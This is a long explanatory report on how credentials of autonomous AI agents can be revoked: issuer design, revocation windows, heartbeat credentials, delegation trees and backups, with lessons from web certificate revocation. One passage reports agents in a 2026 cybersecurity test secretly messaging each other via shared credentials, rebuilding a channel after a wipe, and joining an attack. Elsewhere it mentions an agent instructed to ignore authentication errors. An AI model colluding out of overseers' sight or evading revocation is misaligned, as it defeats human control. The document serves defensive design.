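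Proposals since the white paper have not settled the matter. Subramanian and Sengupta present a design but don't measure how quickly a revocation takes effect. They point to several IETF drafts on agent identity, including proposals for a naming directory, a federated registry tied to security hardware, and an extension of the OAuth login standard to agents' permissions. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, so these show interest in the problem more than agreement on a solution.

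*Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, a set of slides for an IETF meeting by Duda, Korczynski and colleagues, proposes identifiers derived from an agent's own public key. The slides include no procedure for revocation, but where an agent's details are published would affect who could withdraw them. If an AI company listed the agent under its own web domain, the company could delete the entry. The alternative is a peer-to-peer storage network, where the agent's key signs the entry. The entry expires, but the agent could keep renewing it as long as it had the key.

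The OpenID Foundation's judgement therefore still seems right for agents that deal with strangers. Methods for revoking delegated authority exist, but they help only if the issuer, the agent and every seller adopt the same ones.

### One issuer or several

The purchasing agent depends on a single business credential, so the verification firm can end the agent's standing with every seller that requires that credential by revoking it. This is convenient in an emergency, but the firm might be slow, closed or wrong. Sellers could instead ask for credentials from several issuers, such as the verification firm, a security auditor and an insurer that guarantees payment.

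The effect depends on how many credentials each seller requires. Suppose each of the three issuers independently has a 90% chance of revoking within a day of a fraud report, and a 1% chance each year of revoking by mistake.

| What the seller requires | Chance of stopping a fraudulent agent within a day | Chance per year of wrongly stopping an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| One particular credential | 90% | 1% |
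| All three credentials | 99.9% | About 3% |
| Any one of the three | About 73% | One in a million |

Real issuers would hear the same complaints and might copy each other's decisions, so the differences would be smaller. Still, sellers that require every credential can expect faster revocation and more mistakes. If a seller accepts any one credential, an agent can leave out a revoked one and show another, and the seller may never learn of the revocation.

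Issuers may also disagree about whether fraud is a reason to revoke. The verification firm states only that the agent buys for a registered company, which remains true even if the agent places fraudulent orders. Unless the firm's terms allow it to revoke for misconduct, the company could object that the credential is still accurate. An insurer that guarantees payment would have a more direct reason to withdraw, because it would have to cover the losses.

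Additional credentials don't protect a seller who doesn't know who issued them. A fraudster can create ten DIDs in a few seconds and use each to vouch for the agent. Sellers therefore need a list of issuers they trust, and many would probably rely on a list that someone else maintains. By removing an issuer, the maintainer could revoke the standing of every agent that depends on it, a power close to that of the central authority that DIDs eliminated.

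## What an agent can still do after revocation

The harm an agent can do during the revocation window depends on its speed as well as the window's length. In one minute, a person who clicks once a second can take 60 actions, while the purchasing agent's 50 sub-agents can make 6,000 calls.

### How many actions fit into the window

Suppose an agent performs v actions a second, and sellers accept its credential until it expires. In the worst case, the issuer decides to revoke the credential just after renewing it, and the agent can perform up to v × TTL more actions, where TTL is the credential's full lifetime. If the issuer instead alerts every seller, and every alert arrives, the limit is v × the network delay.

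Both limits rise with the agent's speed. A credential that allows only n actions before renewal sets a limit that does not depend on speed. If the agent has used k of those actions when the issuer decides to revoke, the issuer refuses the next renewal, and the agent can perform only the remaining n − k actions, which is at most n.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares these methods in a simulation that counts time in ticks. In one scenario, an agent that updates sales records performs 100 actions per tick, and the issuer revokes its credential at the start.

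| How the revocation takes effect | Limit on further actions | Unauthorised actions in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The credential expires after 60 ticks | v × TTL | 6,000 |
| The agent's credential gets a fresh check every 23 ticks | v × (network delay + time between checks) | 2,400 |
| The issuer pushes an alert, which takes 5 ticks | v × network delay | 500 |
| The credential allows 50 actions | n | 50 |

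The results match the formulas exactly because the simulated agent worked at a constant speed and the network never failed. They confirm the arithmetic but don't show how a real system would perform. The match for periodic checks also depends on assuming a network delay of one tick, although the scenario's delay is five ticks, which would raise the limit to 2,800.

Action budgets do not always limit an agent more than expiring credentials do. In a simulated bank where each of ten agents acted on about half of the ticks, budgets of 60 actions allowed 32 unauthorised actions on average, compared with 30 for expiring credentials and 15 for alerts. The agents were so slow that their credentials expired before a budget made much difference. An agent that makes one call a day could keep a budget of 50 for more than a month, so a credential should have both a budget and an expiry time. The agent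 can then take at most n or v × TTL actions, whichever is smaller, where n is the budget, v is the agent's rate of action and TTL is the credential's lifetime.

The simulation also treats every action as equal. A fraudulent agent could use its last 50 actions to place the 50 largest orders it can find. Parakhin accepts this limitation, and adds that revocation doesn't remove information the agent has already read. The simulated agents count their own actions, and a fraudulent agent would not do so honestly.

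Smaller budgets limit the harm more tightly but require more renewals. An agent with a budget of 50 actions must contact the issuer once every 50 actions, while an agent with a budget of ten must do so once every ten.

### Delays in real systems

Network delays can keep a revoked credential working for much longer than people expect. The security firm Aikido tested Google API keys, which let programs use services such as Maps and the Gemini AI models. According to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*, the firm ran ten trials in which it deleted a key and then sent three to five requests a second. The deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes and a maximum of 23.

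TechRadar's *You have no way to revoke it faster* reports that customers can't shorten the revocation delay or find out when it has ended. Aikido therefore advises them to allow 30 minutes and watch for unexpected use. Google first declined to change this, but Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that it had reopened the case by 22 May.

In the same tests, newer Gemini keys stopped working in about a minute, and keys for service accounts, which programs use to log in, stopped in about five seconds, so Google's size doesn't explain the delay.

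Revocation can be faster still when every action passes through one checkpoint. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a checkpoint that looked for revocations every five seconds was refusing all requests an average of 2.6 seconds after a revocation, and at most 5.2 seconds after. In *Optional Traps* (2026), a gateway refused an attacker's otherwise valid token 303 milliseconds after the attacker began logging in to a decoy service. That time includes detecting the attack, but it comes from a single run.

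The purchasing agent has no such checkpoint because each seller checks its credentials separately. The slowest seller therefore determines when the window closes.

### Heartbeat credentials

If a company shuts down its main agent, the sub-agents may carry on with tokens that still work. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes credentials that stop working unless the parent agent keeps confirming that it is running. The purchasing agent could use them as follows:

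1. The main agent creates a key and a credential for each sub-agent. The credential ties the sub-agent to a separate "heartbeat" key, which the main agent keeps. Sellers store the public half of the heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds, the main agent signs the number of the current ten-second interval. This signature is the heartbeat, and the main agent sends it to the sub-agents.
3. When a sub-agent wants to place an order, the seller sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with the latest heartbeat, and sends the result back with its credential.
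4. The seller checks both signatures and confirms that the credential belongs with this heartbeat key. It then uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is no more than three intervals old.

The company cuts off all 50 sub-agents by stopping the heartbeats. It doesn't have to send anything to the sub-agents or the sellers, so this works even if a seller has lost its connection to the company.

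The longest possible window is

freshness limit + heartbeat interval + clock error.

Suppose the main agent signs a heartbeat at the start of interval 100 and then stops. Sellers accept that heartbeat through interval 103 and refuse it from the start of interval 104, 40 seconds after the main agent stopped. Those 40 seconds are the 30-second freshness limit plus one ten-second interval. If a seller's clock is one second slow, that seller accepts the heartbeat for 41 seconds.

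Deochake measured a window of 39.2 seconds with these settings. A one-hour OAuth token could last 90 times as long, but only at services that don't check whether the issuer has revoked it.

A larger test used 49 agents in four levels: a root agent, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake stopped the root, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under the test's limit of 20. A smaller test with three levels took 8.16 seconds, slightly over its limit of eight. In another test, an agent followed a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep going, but all ten of its calls failed.

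One weakness of heartbeats is that a fraudulent company in control of the root of the tree would keep them going. Sellers could ask for heartbeats from the verification firm instead, but then an outage at the firm lasting more than 40 seconds could stop every honest agent it covers.

A thief who copies the parent's heartbeat key can also keep signing heartbeats. To stop the thief, someone has to tell every seller to discard the stored public key, which again depends on a message reaching them all. Deochake therefore recommends keeping the key in secure hardware. A parent can sign heartbeats in advance to cover a planned disconnection, but anyone who holds those heartbeats can use them until their intervals pass.

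Cutting off one sub-agent is harder than cutting off all of them. Deochake suggests that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that sub-agent. But a heartbeat doesn't specify which sub-agent it is for, so the excluded one could get a copy from any of the other 49 sub-agents and keep running.

Sellers also have to adopt the scheme and keep their clocks accurate. A clock that runs 30 seconds slow extends the window to 70 seconds. Deochake needed only 14 to 18 lines of code to add heartbeats to each of three common styles of agent software, but every seller would have to add its own check. A revoked agent could still use ordinary tokens at sellers without one.

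| How sellers stop the sub-agents | Longest window | Most calls by all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens, with no check for revocation | 1 hour | 360,000 |
| Keys that behave like the slowest Google key | 23 minutes | 138,000 |
| Heartbeats every ten seconds | 40 seconds | 4,000 |
| A budget of 50 calls for each sub-agent | 25 seconds at full speed | 2,500 |
| A check for revocations every five seconds | 5.2 seconds | 520 |

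The budget figure assumes that sellers share their counts. At two calls a second, budgets are only slightly better than heartbeats. If each sub-agent made 200 calls a second, heartbeats would allow 400,000 calls while budgets would still allow 2,500.

### Revoking one branch of a delegation tree

*VERA* (2026) explains that when an agent has delegated work, revoking it and everything below it can stop too many agents or too few. Suppose one sub-agent compares prices for both the purchasing agent and another company. Revoking everything below the purchasing agent would cut off the other company's work too. Revoking only the agents that the purchasing agent's company runs would miss any that a partner's agent has started on its behalf.

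*VERA* proposes revoking a particular delegation, which is a link between two agents. Agents whose authority came through that link should then lose it, unless another chain of valid links still authorises them. The price-comparing sub-agent keeps its authority because the other company also authorised it. Someone still has to tell every service which agents have lost authority.

Zhu and Wang point out that a shared sub-agent could also misuse its remaining authority by finishing the purchasing agent's job under the other company's permission. Services therefore need to track which permission each job depends on, and let a job switch to a second permission only if that permission independently covers it.

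An agent can also spread a problem to another by sharing information, even when neither delegated work to the other. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a smart-home service. A planning agent wrote a schedule with a faulty entry, and an assistant read it and began controlling a lamp. The researchers raised the alarm 15 seconds after the assistant started work. Blocking the planner's output then made no difference, and the assistant still sent an average of 13 faulty commands. Shutting down the whole team protected the lamp but stopped the assistant from answering any questions.

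Airlock records what each agent has read, so it can find and restrict the agents that a bad output has reached. It blocked all the faulty lamp commands while a separate automation agent kept working. But the controls are not immediate, and at the busiest site it took up to 2.3 seconds for 99% of the controller's commands to take effect. Airlock also requires every agent to run under its software, so it would help the purchasing agent's company with its own 50 sub-agents but not with the sellers' agents.

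### Work already under way

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents) and found that in all of them an action could still take effect after the software had reported a cancellation. One common reason is that the tool runs in a separate thread, which the cancellation doesn't interrupt. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through.

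Jobs that an agent has left with other services, such as a repeat order scheduled for midnight, can also outlast its token. To stop them, Zhu and Wang propose that each service add a fence, a rule that refuses any further action under the withdrawn authority at the moment the action would take effect. They tested this with a worker that had already scheduled an action when the stop request came. The action went through in both runs that only cancelled the task and in a run that only withdrew the authority at its source, but it failed in both runs that added a fence. The tests ran in local software without outside providers, so they show that the mechanism works but not that real services would offer it.

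### Forks, backups and copied secrets

Copying an agent can copy its authority. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and splits in two. If each copy inherits the full limit, together they can spend 200 units. A copy that was offline during a revocation may also come back online with a permission that looks valid.

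One proposed solution is a ledger that records every copy of an agent, divides the remaining budget among the copies and blocks the descendants of a revoked agent. When an operator restores an old version, the ledger treats it as a new agent that needs fresh permission, even if its code is identical. This protection works only if the ledger is trustworthy and every service checks it before acting. A company could arrange this for its own systems, but unrelated sellers have no shared ledger to check.

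Restoring an agent from a backup can also restore permissions it has already used. Many frameworks let an operator return an agent to an earlier state after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee who obtains a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the agent deletes the data, the employee restores the agent to its state before the deletion. The agent then holds the approval again, and the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data.

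Reusing an approval worked in both attempts when the service checked only the approval's signature, but failed when the service kept its own record of used approvals. Similarly, if the agent stores the count for a budget, restoring a backup resets that count.

A restored agent can also accidentally repeat an action. Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a point just before an action it had already completed, and it repeated the action in all ten trials. In their example of a bank transfer, the agent writes a new reference number on the second attempt, so the bank doesn't recognise the payment as a duplicate. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll an agent back.

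After revocation, an agent may still hold secrets that were never issued to it. The purchasing agent might have found the company's payment key in a shared folder, and that key would keep working after every issuer had revoked the agent's own credentials. Companies are often slow to deal with leaked secrets. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found that API credentials exposed on websites stayed public for an average of 12 months, and only about 10% disappeared in the first month. After an incident, the company should replace every secret the agent could have read, even without evidence that the agent used it.

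Shared access can also let new agents continue what earlier ones began. Zhan and colleagues report that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026 used credentials for a shared software repository to leave each other messages. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but agents apparently still had a way to send messages. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face.

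### Confirming that a revocation worked

An acknowledgement that a revocation has arrived doesn't prove that anyone is enforcing it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the process into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues an alert and gets an acknowledgement from the receiving system, which then stores the alert. Each gateway that controls access to a tool must then start refusing the agent. Finally, the agent's actions must have no effect for a set period.

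The researchers built a system with two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, and sent revocations through the Shared Signals Framework. They then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every alert, so the revocation appeared to have succeeded. But the revocation never reached its four gateways, and 112 of the 225 test calls changed a file or a database.

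Exactly 112 calls got through in each of the 30 repetitions, and in another 30 on a second set of servers, because the researchers had assigned that many to the disconnected gateways. The experiment shows what happens when this connection fails, but not how often it fails in practice.

Liu and colleagues also tested an AI agent that chose each call after seeing the result of the previous one. The gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made after the revocation when the connection was working, but when it was broken, the agent made 344 calls, 145 of which changed something.

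Confirmation from every gateway is better evidence, but it can still mislead. An action may have taken effect before the gateway started refusing calls, or nobody may have checked whether any action did. The researchers therefore compare the gateways' reports with the files and databases themselves. Even this comparison can show only that a known set of gateways blocked a known set of calls during the observation period.

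A marketplace can meet that standard because it knows its own gateways. The purchasing agent's verification firm can't, because a shared status list keeps it from learning which sellers accept its credentials. The firm can ask the three sellers that complained to confirm that they now refuse the agent and to search their records for orders placed after the revocation. It has to assume that sellers it doesn't know about might still accept the agent until the credential expires.

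The firm should also be willing to report that it doesn't know whether the agent's authority has ended. Zhu and Wang allow three answers: the authority has ended, it has not, or the evidence is insufficient. Under their rules, a service that doesn't reply by a deadline never counts as stopped.

### A test to run before deployment

A company can find many of these gaps before its agent starts trading. It should use test accounts and harmless orders, and ask some of its regular sellers to take part.

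1. List every service, token, queue, timer, backup and secret that the agent can reach.
2. Run all 50 sub-agents at full speed. Take one of them offline, leave an order waiting in a queue, and schedule another for later.
3. Save a backup, use up a single-use approval, and then revoke the agent's credentials. Keep sending requests with the old credentials, including from a separate machine that has a copy of them.
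4. Reconnect the offline sub-agent, restore the backup and try the used approval again.
5. Repeat the test with a fault, such as a seller that can't download the status list or a receiver that stores alerts without passing them on.
6. Search the sellers' records for orders that took effect after the revocation. Continue until the longest expiry time and the last scheduled job have passed.

A revocation test should check that an unrelated agent can keep trading throughout, since otherwise a system that refuses everyone would pass. *Optional Traps* included this kind of check, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests after the gateway had cut off the attacker.

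The company should compare the number of late calls with the limit it calculated in advance. With heartbeats, more than 4,000 calls would mean that a clock is slow, a seller isn't checking, or the agent has access that nobody listed. Even if the total is below 4,000, there could still be a problem at one seller, so the company should also check when each seller last accepted a call from the agent. If a seller can't supply that record, the company should plan for the agent's credentials to work there until they expire.

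## What web certificates show about revocation at scale

The organisations that issue website certificates can't contact all the billions of browsers that rely on them. They have had this problem for decades, and the purchasing agent's verification firm has the same problem with sellers.

A web certificate links a domain name to a public key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain, and browsers accept it if they trust that CA. A thief who copies a site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires or browsers receive notice that the CA has revoked it.

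### Revocation lists and online checks

The oldest way to tell browsers that a certificate has been revoked is a certificate revocation list, a signed file with the serial number of every certificate a certificate authority has revoked. A browser has to download the whole file to check one certificate. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, found that the median certificate's list was 51 kB and one list had grown to 76 MB.

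The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser check the status of a single certificate. The browser sends the serial number to the CA's server and receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", usually within a quarter of a second. But the CA then learns which site the user is visiting, and so does anyone watching the connection, because browsers typically send these requests unencrypted.

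With either method, the browser sometimes gets no answer. If it then rejects the certificate, the user sees an error on a page that a less strict browser would load. Browser makers didn't want their products to seem broken whenever a CA's server was down, so most browsers failed open, meaning they accepted the certificate anyway.

Suppose a thief has copied a bank's key and is on the same café Wi-Fi as one of the bank's customers. The thief redirects the customer's browser to a fake site and blocks the browser's request to ask the CA whether the certificate has been revoked. The browser waits, gives up and shows the fake site as genuine. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) calls accepting a certificate when the check gets no answer, known as failing open, "effectively equivalent to not checking", because a thief who can redirect the customer's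 traffic can usually block the check too.

One remedy is OCSP stapling, in which the website's server fetches a recent signed answer and sends it with the certificate. This is faster and more private, but a thief can leave the answer out. A site could guard against this with a setting called Must-Staple, which instructs browsers to reject its certificate unless an answer comes with it. Very few sites used the setting, according to *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, the timetable for dropping the protocol from Let's Encrypt, a free, non-profit CA.

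### What site owners did after Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, encryption software that many web servers use. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and get back up to 64 kB of the server's memory, which might include its private key. OpenSSL kept no record of these messages. After the flaw became public on 7 April 2014, the owner of every affected site needed to update the software, get a new certificate with a new key, and have the CA revoke the old one. Because they all had the same reason to act at the same time, researchers could measure how quickly site owners had their old certificates revoked.

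In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used roughly weekly internet scans to track certificates from the million most popular domains. They found 107,712 certificates whose keys could have leaked. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, owners had replaced only 27% of them, and CAs had revoked fewer than 13%. Many owners seem to have thought a new certificate was enough. Of the certificates they replaced because of Heartbleed, 60% remained unrevoked, so a thief with the old key could still have used the old certificate.

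Revocations dropped every weekend, which suggests that the delay came from waiting for people to act. The CAs' systems were not the main cause, since about 95% of the revocation lists were less than a day old and CAs could have added new entries quickly.

*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, covers popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement. Within a month, owners had patched 73% of the vulnerable servers, but only 10% of the sites had new certificates. Of the sites that replaced a certificate, 19% (about 2% of all the vulnerable sites) also revoked the old one, and another 14% kept the same private key, so the replacement did nothing. These figures are worse than those of Zhang and colleagues partly because the most diligent owners had fixed their sites before the first scan.

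Revocation also cost money. When the web company Cloudflare had its customers' certificates revoked, the revocation list of GlobalSign, the CA that had issued them, grew from 2 kB to 4.7 MB. Cloudflare estimated that distributing a list that size would cost about $400,000 a month. StartCom, a CA that issued certificates for free, kept charging customers to revoke them.

Warnings helped somewhat. Durumeric and colleagues emailed half of the contacts responsible for servers that were still vulnerable, and waited before emailing the rest. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun to update their servers, compared with 26.8% of the second. Warning an agent's operator may also help, but most of the server operators who were warned had not begun to update after eight days.

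### What browsers did with the revocations

Liu and colleagues tested whether revoking a certificate protected anyone after a CA had published the revocation. They built 244 test sites, each with a different combination of certificates and faults. On some, the CA had revoked a certificate, and on others, the server that should report a certificate's status was missing or did not respond. They visited the sites with 30 combinations of browser and operating system.

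By default, no browser made all the checks and rejected certificates whose status it couldn't learn. Internet Explorer came closest. Firefox ignored revocation lists, and no mobile browser checked for revocation. Two Android browsers requested stapled OCSP responses but accepted certificates even when the response was "revoked".

Chrome relied mainly on a short list of revoked certificates that Google compiled and sent to every copy of the browser. An attacker on a café's Wi-Fi can't block a list that is already on the customer's laptop. But Google limited the list to 250 kB, and it covered 41,105 of the 11.5 million revocations that the researchers found, or 0.35%.

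According to the researchers, site owners saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked whether they had been revoked, and browser makers saw little point in checking because owners rarely revoked them.

### Lists inside the browser

Mozilla has since built a list of revoked certificates for Firefox that is small enough to send to every user and complete enough to replace online checks. Mozilla's *CRLite*, a post from August 2025, describes how Firefox downloads an encoding of every known revocation, updates it every 12 hours and checks certificates against it without contacting a server.

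The compression depends on Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs in which CAs record the certificates they issue. A compact filter flags all the revoked certificates, but also some valid ones. Because the logs include the valid certificates, Mozilla can find these errors in advance and add a second filter that corrects them. The resulting download is about 300 kB a day, compared with 300 MB for all of the CAs' roughly 3,000 lists.

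Chrome's list was twice that size, at 600 kB, and included about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%. Google picks the revocations it considers important, but Mozilla argues that nobody can do this reliably, because CAs give no reason for about half of all revocations. CRLite also made Firefox faster. The median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds as CRLite's share of checks rose from zero to 80%.

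Meanwhile, OCSP is disappearing. In 2023, the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, made OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory again. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, mainly to protect users' privacy, as Aas (2025) explains in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. Google's CA, Google Trust Services, postponed its own OCSP shutdown to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (Google Trust Services, 2025, *October 2025*).

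*Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) proposes that a certificate authority (CA) publish the serial numbers of revoked certificates as signed records in the domain name system (DNS), which browsers already use to find a site's address. The servers that look up addresses for users would keep copies of these records and could answer 99.8% of checks without contacting the CA. A CA the size of Let's Encrypt could cover 612 million certificates with 345 MB of records.

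This scheme, RevDNS, would spare browsers from storing a list, but an attacker on the same network might still block the lookup. The browser would then again have to choose between failing open and failing closed. Browser makers would also have to adopt the scheme. Chromium, the software Chrome is based on, once included code for DANE, a related scheme that puts sites' keys in DNS. Its developers later removed that code, as Farrell (2025) recalls in *Against against DNS*, a mailing-list post.

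### Certificates that expire sooner

Shorter lifetimes protect even browsers that never check for revocation. In 2015, many certificates lasted for years, and Zhang and colleagues calculated that some unrevoked Heartbleed certificates would remain valid until 2020. By August 2025 the maximum lifetime was 398 days, and the industry has agreed to reduce it to 47 days by 2029.

Let's Encrypt, whose certificates have lasted 90 days, is moving faster. According to de Wet's *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*, it planned to begin issuing 45-day certificates in May 2026, a change that will eventually affect 700 million websites. Let's Encrypt also offers six-day certificates.

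The technology news site LWN explains such short lifetimes by noting that a web server that can automatically fetch a new OCSP response every few days can just as well fetch a new certificate. An OCSP response could itself stay valid for days, so checking one adds little when the certificate expires just as quickly.

Agents would need far shorter time limits than websites because the purchasing agent's sub-agents could make 4.3 million calls in the 12 hours between Firefox's updates.

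### DigiCert's mass revocation of July 2024

CAs sometimes have to revoke certificates because of their own mistakes. A customer can prove that it controls a domain by adding a DNS record containing a random value that the CA supplies. In July 2024, DigiCert (2024), a large American CA, announced that it had not done this check properly for some certificates because it had left out the required underscore before the random value.

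The CA/Browser Forum's rules required DigiCert to revoke all 83,267 affected certificates within 24 hours. Rowley's *DigiCert* (2024), the company's incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, lists the times of the main events.

| Time after the notice to customers | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | DigiCert tells customers that it will revoke their certificates within 24 hours |
| 13 hours | DigiCert learns that a customer has asked a court to stop it |
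| 20 hours | The court forbids DigiCert to revoke that customer's certificates |
| 21 hours | DigiCert decides to give all customers up to 120 hours |
| 117 hours | DigiCert finishes revoking the 83,267 certificates |

The customer, a health-industry company called Alegeus Technologies, emailed DigiCert about three hours after the notice and received a reply three hours later, according to the CA/Browser Forum's slides on the case, *Dealing with TROs* (2025). The next morning Alegeus applied for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. DigiCert's standard customer agreement allowed it to revoke certificates without notice when industry rules required revocation, but that didn't prevent the order.

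The order protected only Alegeus. DigiCert extended the deadline for everyone because other customers, including some that ran critical infrastructure, also couldn't replace their certificates in time. It had planned to refuse all requests for delay, so it had kept no record of which customers had a strong case. When it began to consider exceptions, so many customers asked for one that its staff couldn't review all the requests before the new deadline.

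Many customers didn't know they needed to act. Some took DigiCert's email for a phishing attempt, and others didn't log in to their accounts during the five days. Rowley names the lack of automation as the main obstacle, since most of the affected organisations still replaced certificates by hand. Even some that had automated the work couldn't finish within 24 hours.

One commenter on the incident report argued that DigiCert should have revoked first and told customers afterwards, which would have left no time for a lawsuit. That would make sense for a stolen key, but the problem here was a missing underscore, and revoking without notice could have cut off hospitals or other essential services over a mistake their operators hadn't made.

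### When browsers stop trusting an issuer

CAs have a strong reason to follow the 24-hour rule, because browser makers can stop trusting those that break it. Each browser or operating system comes with a list of root certificates belonging to the CAs it trusts. No higher authority can revoke a root certificate, so the only way to withdraw one is to remove it from that list. Apple's list contained 222 root certificates when Liu and colleagues did their study. With few exceptions, any trusted CA can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless CA puts every website at risk.

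About a month before DigiCert's mass revocation, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust, another established CA. Google's reasons included "a pattern of compliance failures" and broken promises to improve. Many of the failures were late revocations, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), which suggests DigiCert would have been anxious to avoid the same reputation.

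DigiCert asked Google's Chrome team what it thought of a delay. The team replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions, because the whole forum set the rules. It added that this delay alone would not be grounds for action against DigiCert, but it always considered the wider context. DigiCert therefore had to decide for itself, knowing that Google could later hold the decision against it.

A few browser makers are thus the final authority in a system with hundreds of trusted roots. They don't issue the certificates or write the rules alone, but if Chrome rejected a CA, most visitors to its customers' sites would see a warning, so few sites would want its certificates.

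The largest CAs are the hardest to revoke. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) calls them "too big to be revoked". GoDaddy had issued about a fifth of the five million valid certificates in the 2015 study, so if browsers had rejected all of GoDaddy's certificates at once, they would have broken a large part of the web.

### What carries over to agents

Verification firms and sellers could avoid some of the web's difficulties. Agents already renew their credentials automatically, so a firm that discovered a mistake like DigiCert's could correct it at the next renewal, without revoking anything. A court order that only forbade revocation would achieve little, because the credential would still expire. A company that wanted to keep its credential would need an order forcing the firm to renew it.

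Failing open is also less dangerous for a seller than for someone on café Wi-Fi. The purchasing agent connects from its own server and doesn't control the seller's connection to the status list. It could try to overwhelm the list's server with traffic, but that is harder than blocking one person's Wi-Fi, and other sellers would notice.

Pushed lists would be harder to reproduce for agents. Mozilla can compress millions of revocations because public logs list which certificates exist, and it can deliver the result because it controls the software that checks certificates. Agents' credentials have no such logs, and a company might not want one because competitors could see which agents it runs and when it started them. Sellers would also check credentials with many different programs, which no single company can update.

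Web certificates, like the purchasing agent's business credential, don't show whether their holders behave well. A CA checks that an applicant controls a domain, and a fraudulent shop can pass that test as easily as an honest one. DigiCert's standard agreement also allows it to revoke a certificate used for fraud. A verification firm with a similar term would need a way to investigate complaints, and investigating them is slower and more open to dispute than checking a DNS record.

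Agents also have no equivalent of the browser makers. If a verification firm ignored every fraud report, sellers could stop accepting its credentials, but each would have to find out about the problem and decide for itself. Google can make that decision for nearly everyone who uses Chrome because few users change its default list of CAs. A large marketplace could do the same for its own sellers, but the purchasing agent could go on trading with sellers elsewhere that still trusted the firm.

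## Removing an agent from registries and domain names

After an issuer revokes an agent's credential, new trading partners may still find the agent in a public directory. To reach the purchasing agent, a seller follows a chain of pointers. The entry in the blockchain registry gives the location of a registration file, the file gives a web address, and the domain name in that address leads to the rented server. Different people control each link, and breaking any one makes the agent harder to find.

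Delisting hurts a buyer less than a shop, which needs customers to find it. The purchasing agent contacts sellers itself and can send orders without a working listing. It would mainly lose the messages that sellers send to its web address, such as quotes and delivery notices. Sellers that look up the listing before accepting an order might also refuse to sell to it.

### Who can change an ERC-8004 entry

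The only ways to write to the identity registry in the August 2025 draft of ERC-8004 were to create an entry or update one. Both operations had to come from the agent's own address, and there was no way to delete an entry. This made the identifier "censorship-resistant", because no seller, hosting company or court could change an entry without the agent's key.

The standard has since changed, and *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) describes it as a draft that has already been redesigned once. The owner of an entry's token can now authorise someone else to update the entry, but the registry's program still rejects unauthorised changes.

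Even the owner can't erase the entry's history. Quicknode, which runs a search site for agents, explains in its guide *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* that the blockchain keeps every earlier pointer to the agent's file in order. If the purchasing agent's owner switched to a new file after the fraud, investigators could see when that happened and where the old file had been, though the file itself might be gone.

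An honest owner can still disown an agent. The registry lists a wallet for each agent in addition to the owner's address, and the owner can clear the wallet entry. Quicknode advises treating anything the agent signs after that as unverified. As with a DID, this helps against a stolen key only if the company keeps the owner's key apart from the agent's. By default, the agent's wallet and the owner's address are the same.

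Whoever can upgrade the registry's program may have more power than the standard suggests. docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software library, gives the program's name as "IdentityRegistryUpgradeable". An upgradeable program on Ethereum keeps its address when someone with the right key replaces its code. The holder of that key could probably add a way to freeze or hide entries. Using it against one agent would undermine the registry's main selling point, but a court might order it anyway.

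Some registries include a way to revoke an entry, but outsiders can't necessarily use it. Concordium's *CIS-8004* (2026), which adapts the standard to another blockchain, lets only an agent's owner mark it as revoked and give a reason, and it provides no way to reverse the revocation. But Concordium links every account to a verified real-world identity, so a court would at least have someone it could order to revoke the agent.

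Open registration also allows false entries. A participant on Ethereum's discussion forum pointed out that someone could list an agent under a domain they don't own, because the registry's program can't verify who owns it. Sellers can instead check the domain itself. Pinata, a file-hosting company, describes a check in which the domain hosts a small file naming the agent's registry entry. *ENSIP-25* (premm.eth, raffy.eth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar record for names on Ethereum. A domain's owner can therefore disown an agent by deleting the file. The registry entry remains, but sellers that check no longer find a match.

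### Directories with someone in charge

A company that runs its own agent store can easily delete a listing, but the agent may still appear in other directories, depending on where those directories get their information.

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index called NANDA that would connect many directories. Some agents would register with the index directly. For others, the index would only point to a company's registry, and the company would decide which agents to show. If the company removed an agent, people following the index's pointer would reach the registry but not find the agent there.

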